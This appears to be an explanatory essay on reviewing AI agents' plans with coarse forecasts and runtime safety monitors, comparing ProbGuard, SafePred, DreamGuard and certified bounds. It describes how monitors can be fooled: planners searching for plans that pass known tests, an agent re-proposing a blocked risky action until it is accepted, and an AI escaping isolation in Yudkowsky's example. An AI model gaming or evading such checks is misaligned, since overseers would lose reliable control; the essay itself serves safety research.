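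Sometimes the reviewer can change the plan instead of running the test. If an office manager assigns the contractor a random machine after the planner has finished, the risk returns to 2.18%, whatever machine the planner had in mind. This works even if nobody has heard of saved logins, as long as the reviewer realises that the planner could exploit the choice of machine. However, random assignment also loses any benefit of choosing well. The planner might have picked a machine because it had the right software, which the contractor would then have to install on the assigned machine.

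We would lose far more by rejecting every plan that depends on its details, because inventions generally depend on precise arrangements and most of them would be rejected. An air conditioner stops working if a builder moves one valve, and a login fails if one character of the password is wrong. A better rule is to ask whether a small change makes the plan harmful, since a plan that merely stops working is usually much less of a problem. An air conditioner with a misplaced valve would pass if it only left the house warm.

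A planner can also learn to pass the test by searching for plans that still look safe after a known set of changes. The plan it finds may still cause harm through a change nobody tried. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that a system's resistance to random disturbances doesn't show that it can resist an attacker who adapts. The reviewer should keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, much as Hu and Tang used fresh questions to test language models.

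### Building plans from tested parts

The reviewer could instead permit only components that people have already tested. Suppose a hospital approves 100 standard ways of installing software, each with a record of results in other hospitals. With only 100 plans to choose from, the largest error in the earlier example averages 2.5 standard deviations instead of 4.9. The winner's average true advantage falls from $34,400 to about $17,700, but the reviewer can compare every forecast with recorded results.

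Testing components gives less assurance when the planner can combine them freely. There are about 75 million ways to choose five components from a list of 100. Testing each component alone takes 100 tests, testing every pair takes 4,950, and testing every group of three takes 161,700. Testing single components is enough only if they affect one another solely through a few quantities that the reviewer tracks. Even then, the results cover only the conditions tested.

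Isolation can create that condition. For example, a hospital could put each department's software on a separate computer and let the computers exchange only orders and results in a fixed format. A fault in the canteen's software could then cause a wrong order but couldn't directly change a drug dose. But separate computers cost more, and doctors lose any feature that needs information from several departments at once.

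Yudkowsky's example of noughts and crosses shows how strong isolation can be and how it can fail. A child who knows the basic strategy can always draw against a perfect player, because the game has so few options. But the computer running the game is part of the physical world, and the child loses this guarantee if the computer can turn its circuits into a radio, contact someone nearby and pay them to punch the child.

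Restricting a planner to tested components limits new inventions the most. A 10th-century builder under this restriction could cool a building with stone, shade and running water, but could never assemble an air conditioner. A hospital might accept the restriction, since software that other hospitals already use is often good enough. Someone who wants an AI to invent a new source of energy can't accept it, because the essential component doesn't exist yet. They would have to allow new components one at a time and test each in isolation, which may take years.

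### Limits that hold however hard the planner searches

A conservative bound applies to every plan it covers, so a planner can't find an exception by searching unless an assumption is false. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes making such bounds the basis of AI safety. Its framework has much the same parts as the Safeguarded AI programme: a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee.

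In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification would give much weaker assurance than the word "proof" suggests, because a proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on. For threats such as engineered diseases, nobody can model the human body completely enough, or measure its starting state precisely enough, to prove that a given molecule is harmless.

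Someone with years of experience in quantum chemistry raised a similar objection to davidad's plan. Simulating a cube of material one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and chemists still can't reliably predict from such simulations whether a material will be a superconductor. If an AI proposed a device that relied on a subtle quantum effect, a guarantee based on a model that left out this effect could be false.

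A conservative bound doesn't always require a simulation of this kind. A fire inspector can calculate an upper limit on the heat a locked store of fuel could release by measuring the amount of fuel, without predicting how the flames would spread. Dickson's objection is strongest where no such shortcut exists. In biology, for example, a tiny amount of a virus can multiply, so the size of the first dose places no useful limit on the number of deaths.

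How many useful plans are lost depends on how tight the bound is. In the saved-login example, a loose bound made the reviewer reject every plan. Another critic of davidad's plan asked how it would handle household robots, software that people run on their own computers, or a highly efficient robot factory designed by AI. If the checker had to reject all of these, people would have a strong incentive to use an AI without it. The critic suggested building small prototypes early to find out which useful plans can pass before spending heavily on the full system.

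## How well do coarse forecasts work for current AI agents?

Small prototypes of plan review already exist for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by choosing one action after another. Most of these prototypes review a single action instead of a whole plan. A monitor forecasts whether the agent's next action will lead to harm and intervenes if the risk is too high.

### A robot leaves the stove on

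Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a paper they revised in 2026, describe a monitor built on a Markov chain. Their example is a household robot that someone asks to make dinner. It puts water on to boil and then gets a second request, to fetch a package from the porch. The safety rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor works in four steps:

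1. **Reduce each situation to a few true-or-false facts.** Here there are three: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. A person who knows the field decides which combinations are unsafe.
2. **Learn transition probabilities from past runs.** In the example, 31 of 184 recorded steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 17%. The monitor also adds one imaginary observation of every possible transition, so that a rare event doesn't get a probability of zero just because it hasn't happened yet.
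3. **Calculate the chance of staying safe.** The monitor follows the chain forward from the present state and finds the probability of never reaching an unsafe one.
4. **Intervene below a threshold.** If the chance of staying safe is 86% and the threshold is 90%, the monitor either halts the robot or adds a warning to its instructions. The warning names the rule and the risky step, and the robot then reconsiders.

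The forecast again relies on lumpability, the assumption that the three facts are enough to predict what happens next. A robot with four errands will probably stay away longer than a robot with one, but this model gives both the same forecast.

### Safer runs and unfinished dinners

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
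|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warns below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halts below 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halts below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halts below 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halts below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Halting runs at random would cut unsafe runs and completed tasks by the same proportion. The strictest halting rule cut unsafe runs by 94% and completed tasks by 82%, so the forecast distinguished dangerous runs from safe ones, but not sharply. Warnings worked much better than halting. With warnings, the robot completed about as many tasks as under the most lenient halting rule and had half as many unsafe runs.

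The second test used Apollo, a driving system that doesn't contain a language model, in a simulator. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, the monitor always raised an alarm beforehand. The researchers also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms:

| Threshold | Warning time in the seven scenarios | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
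| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

At the 70% threshold, the monitor raised an alarm on every drive, safe or not, so its 38-second warning is worth little. At 30%, it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios it gave less than a second of warning. The calculation takes about a tenth of a second.

In both tests, the monitor learned from only 30 runs per task or driving scenario. If a danger turns up in 2% of runs, as saved logins did in the earlier example, there is a 55% chance that 30 runs won't include it. The researchers calculated that formally guaranteeing a forecast within 10 percentage points of the truth would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. The household robot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so its rate of unsafe behavior is weak evidence about current agents. The learned probabilities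 are also specific to that agent, so a new model would need new runs.

More runs would not make up for omitted detail, for the same reason that more records did not help with the saved logins. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues state that their guarantees cover errors in estimating probabilities but not errors from an inadequate abstraction.

### Forecasts in words

Someone has to choose the facts for a monitor like ProbGuard. This is harder for an agent that uses a computer than for a robot in a kitchen, because the agent can get into far more situations. A language model can instead describe whatever seems relevant. In *SIMURA*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025) had already tried this for planning. They argued that simulating the world in full detail is infeasible and unnecessary, and built a web agent that plans using short summaries in ordinary language. In experiments from 2024, their agent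 completed 32.2% of a set of flight searches, compared with none for a popular open-source agent.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts to screen an agent's actions for harm. Before each action, a language model receives the contents of the screen, the proposed action and a list of safety policies. It predicts what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for instance by blocking a later step or doing something irreversible. It then lists the policies that the action would break. If the risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation and has to propose another action. In one example, an agent upgrades a computer's main copy of the Python programming language to get one project running. The project then works, but other parts of the system that relied on the old version may break.

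Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent that ran on GPT-4o, on two sets of tasks. OS-Harm has ordinary computer tasks in which the agent might misbehave or meet malicious instructions, and WASP has web pages with malicious instructions planted in them. They compared it with HarmonyGuard, their earlier monitor, which judges only the present situation:

| | OS-Harm: obeyed policies | OS-Harm: finished task | WASP: obeyed policies | WASP: finished task |
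|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred made the agent both safer and more successful, unlike ProbGuard. The improvement came partly because SafePred's feedback is also advice on how to do the task, so the results don't isolate the value of forecasting harm. With SafePred, the agent used almost twice as many tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) as it did without it.

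There is little evidence on delayed harm, which is the reason for forecasting. Chen and colleagues picked out 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, and the agent obeyed the policies in 41 of them with no monitor. With SafePred, it obeyed them in all 44. When they removed the long-term part of the forecast, the number fell back to 41, so the apparent benefit of looking further ahead was limited to three tasks.

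### A summary that the software learns for itself

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) replaces both the list of facts and the written forecast with a small neural network, which compresses everything the agent has done so far into a fixed-size set of numbers and updates them after each step. The network first learns to predict what the agent will see next. It then learns from labelled examples to give two scores, one for whether the next action is itself harmful and one for whether danger is building up. DreamGuard interrupts the agent if either the first score or a combination of the two is too high. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

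The training data came from *SafetyDrift* (2026), which also includes its own coarse model. The model sorts each moment of a run into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", and learns a Markov chain from 285 runs. An agent at the "mild" level had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step.

Lin and colleagues tested DreamGuard on other runs from SafetyDrift and on three sets of tasks it had not trained on. They also ran SafePred on all four:

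| Test | DreamGuard: dangerous runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: dangerous runs caught | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard did best on the kind of run it had trained on, but that test seems to have had only 27 dangerous runs and 27 safe ones, since the percentages are all multiples of 1/27. This makes the result less reliable than it looks. On unfamiliar tasks, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the dangerous runs. On AgentDojo, a reviewer who dislikes false alarms might prefer Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety filter. It caught 67.4% of dangerous runs, fewer than DreamGuard, but raised false alarms on only 6.3% of safe ones.

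SafePred did far worse here than in its designers' own tests. One reason may be that these were recordings, so the agent could not act on SafePred's advice. But SafePred also did poorly in a live test by Lin and colleagues, with an agent running on GPT-5.1. Of 48 dangerous cases, 9 ended safely with no monitor, 20 with SafePred, 32 with DreamGuard's best rival and 35 with DreamGuard. The agent completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks with either of the last two monitors, compared with 49 with no monitor.

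### How an accurate forecaster can miss most of the danger

A forecaster's accuracy is the share of all its forecasts that turn out right. Its recall is the share of the real dangers that it catches. The two can be very different when danger is rare. Of the 1,000 plans in the saved-login example, about 22 led to a breach, and 12 of those were among the 20 plans that used a machine with a saved login:

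| Forecaster | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts "no breach" | 97.8% | 0% |
| Forecasts a breach whenever there is a saved login | 98.2% | 55% |
| Always forecasts "breach" | 2.2% | 100% |

Discovering the most important fact raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because nearly all the forecasts were already right. Comparing the first two forecasters by accuracy would therefore show hardly any difference.

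In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in November that language models with fairly high accuracy often missed many of the risky actions they were asked to predict. They gave seven models recordings of agents at work and asked whether a particular upcoming action would be risky, looking up to six actions ahead in office tasks and three in household tasks. For several models, recall (the share of risky actions they caught) fell sharply beyond the next action, even though accuracy barely changed. The decline was not steady for every model, and recall stayed comparatively stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, which its developers trained to simulate agents' surroundings.

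Some of that decline may come from the test's design. To predict whether the fifth action from now will be risky, a forecaster has to guess what the agent will do before then, and the recording shows only one of the things it might have done. Someone reviewing a complete plan can read the later steps, so the test may be harder than plan review in this respect, though the reviewer would still have to work out what those steps do.

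### Do forecasts make agents safer?

Zhao and colleagues also ran agents live under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, it could ask for one and ignore it. In the third, every action that qualified for checking needed a favorable forecast before the agent could carry it out, and the agent had to revise any action that failed. They used four models, each of which normally made the forecasts for its own actions. The table compares the first condition with the third. The two office columns are scores out of 100, and the last column counts runs that were both successful and demonstrably safe:

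| Model | Office: obeying safety limits | Office: completing tasks | Household: safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Compulsory checks helped all four models stay within limits in the office tasks, although two of them completed noticeably less work. In the household tasks, only Gemini improved. The checks also multiplied the number of tokens used by 6.3 in the office tasks and 3.2 in the household tasks.

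Optional forecasts had less effect, and in the office tasks they made two of the four models less safe. Agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of office runs and hardly ever in household runs. After requesting one, they usually changed their next action, but rarely from an unsafe action to a safe one. In one run, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to file a compliance report it had already drafted, and the filing broke a rule about access to other cases.

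A compulsory check can also allow an action it previously blocked, even though the danger remains. In one household run, the agent was about to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The forecaster blocked this, and its feedback was to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't support switching off that strip, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the forecaster put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, and allowed the action. The strip was still on, and the run failed its safety check.

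### Corrupting the forecast

To find out whether the content of a forecast matters, Zhao and colleagues corrupted it in five ways while keeping the checks compulsory. They also tried replacing it with something better, the actual result of carrying out the action in a separate copy of the agent's environment. Here are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the office tasks:

| Forecast | Obeying safety limits | Completing tasks |
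|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Forecast reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result in a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The safety gains survived the corruption, but four of the five corruptions changed only the text the agent could read, not the verdict on whether an action was risky. The check could therefore keep blocking risky actions even when the explanation was about folders and documents. For this model, the verdict seems to have provided the safety, and the explanation helped the agent find another way to finish the job. For Gemini, three of these four corruptions lowered both scores. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one Zhao and colleagues draw, which is that agents don't faithfully use forecasts.

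Only the reversed forecast had the wrong verdict. It blocked actions that the forecaster rated safe and allowed those it rated risky, yet it got the highest safety score in the table because the agent finished so little that it had few opportunities to break a rule. With Gemini, the reversed forecast scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completing tasks. A reviewer can get the same result by rejecting nearly everything, so a safety score means little without a task-completion score.

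Testing each action in a copy barely changed Qwen's or GLM's safety score, but raised Gemini's from 72.2 to 82.4. Better information about the next action can therefore help, but it doesn't show what that action will make possible later.

### Changing what the model tracks

None of these four projects measured how adding or removing one tracked variable changed the forecasts. A hospital board would need that experiment to know whether its list of variables was long enough. In the closest test, Lin and colleagues removed DreamGuard's memory of earlier steps. It then flagged every dangerous run in ASSE-Security, but also 73.7% of the safe ones, while the full version flagged 9.8% of them. The history clearly mattered, but DreamGuard stores it as a learned summary, so the test doesn't show which part mattered.

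*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) applied ProbGuard's method to recordings of an agent that fixes software. Nobody had written a list of relevant facts for this agent, and the coarse state was only the type of action it had just taken. Given one failed run and one successful run, the method would rate the failed run as riskier 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A different analysis of the same action types reached 80%. This suggests that ProbGuard depends heavily on well-chosen facts, although the recordings can't show how well it would have done with them. The failures were also unfinished tasks rather than harm to anyone.

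*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) tests an agent with specific information removed. The agent keeps one record of hidden rules, such as side effects that a tool doesn't report, and another of the current state of its work. Removing either record made the agent perform worse. Removing the hidden rules hurt performance most, because the agent no longer knew about the side effects. The experiment measured only the agent's own behavior, but a reviewer who didn't know the hidden rules would presumably miss the same side effects.

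Researchers who look for the shortest adequate summary often aim to preserve an agent's task performance rather than the information a reviewer needs. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) counts a summary as sufficient if an agent performs its tasks as well with the summary as with its full history. Such a summary could omit a saved login that the agent doesn't need for its tasks, even if that login is what a reviewer may most need to know about.

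### Plans from a stronger planner

None of the four projects tested a much stronger planner that searches for plans the forecaster will accept, either. In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, the planner and forecaster were the same model. But compulsory checks already allow a small search, because an agent whose action fails the check can keep proposing others. If a forecaster wrongly accepts 10% of risky actions and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes ten different risky actions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. The agent beside the power strip proposed the same action twice and got it accepted the second time.

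Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested planners that relied on poor forecasters. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, used *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. Their best model predicted the entire next board state correctly 65.1% of the time when given everyone's orders, but only 20.8% when given one player's. When the researchers used such models to choose actions, the models overestimated how well the plans would work, and they helped less when given only one player's orders. A hospital board faces a similar problem, since the outcome of its plan depends on what nurses, patients and suppliers do.

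In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner looked a few steps ahead before each action in a simulated project. It scored 7.5 when it used a program that exactly reproduced the simulation, and 0.0 when it used a language model's forecasts. A simple rule with no forecasts scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8, so planning with the language model's forecasts was worse than not looking ahead. The comparison is a little unfair to the language model, since the planner looked only two steps ahead with it instead of three, and some of its answers were in the wrong format and counted as "nothing changes".

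Both experiments measure success at a task. If a planner overestimates its chances of winning a game, that is a reason to worry about forecasts of harm, but it doesn't show how often a reviewer would approve something dangerous.

### A limit that covers every agent

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, avoid predicting the agent. Like ProbGuard, their method reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts. But it learns only what each type of action does, such as deleting a file, and leaves open which action the agent will choose. A filter lists the actions that the agent may take in each state, always including one that stops and hands control to a person. The method then assumes that the agent will always pick the worst permitted action:

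risk with *k* steps left = the largest value, over all permitted actions, of the sum of P(next state) × (risk from that state with *k* − 1 steps left)

The true probabilities are unknown, so the method uses the most dangerous ones consistent with the records. This gives a conservative bound that holds, at a chosen confidence level, for any agent behind the filter. An operator can therefore switch to a stronger agent without recalculating anything. Baheri and Wei ran seven agents, six of which used language models, in a simulated file system and recorded no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.

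Baheri and Wei also work out what omitted detail can cost. Suppose two histories look identical in the coarse model but lead to different probabilities for the next state. Add up the differences between those probabilities, and call the largest such total η. Over *T* steps, the bound on the risk rises by at most:

½ × *T* × η

If η is 0.01, a 20-step task adds at most 10 percentage points. In the saved-login example, the chance of a breach is 1% on one machine and 60% on another, so η is 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.18, and a single step adds at most 59 points. The bound is still correct but useless. To use the formula, the reviewer has to choose a value for η and check it against past records, which is hard if those records contain no saved logins.

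The method can account for a danger that has never occurred, as long as engineers have anticipated it. They must list every state that each action could lead to, and for actions with too few records the method assumes the worst state on the list. In one test, this kept the bound valid against a hazard absent from the records, while a simpler method that relied on the recorded frequencies wrongly certified the system as safe. The guarantee fails if the engineers leave a possible state off the list.

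Baheri and Wei also assume that an action has the same effects whichever agent takes it. This is reasonable for deleting a particular file but much less so for running a program, because a stronger agent can write a program that does things no earlier agent's program did. The engineers would have to divide that action into narrower ones whose possible effects they can list, or forbid it.
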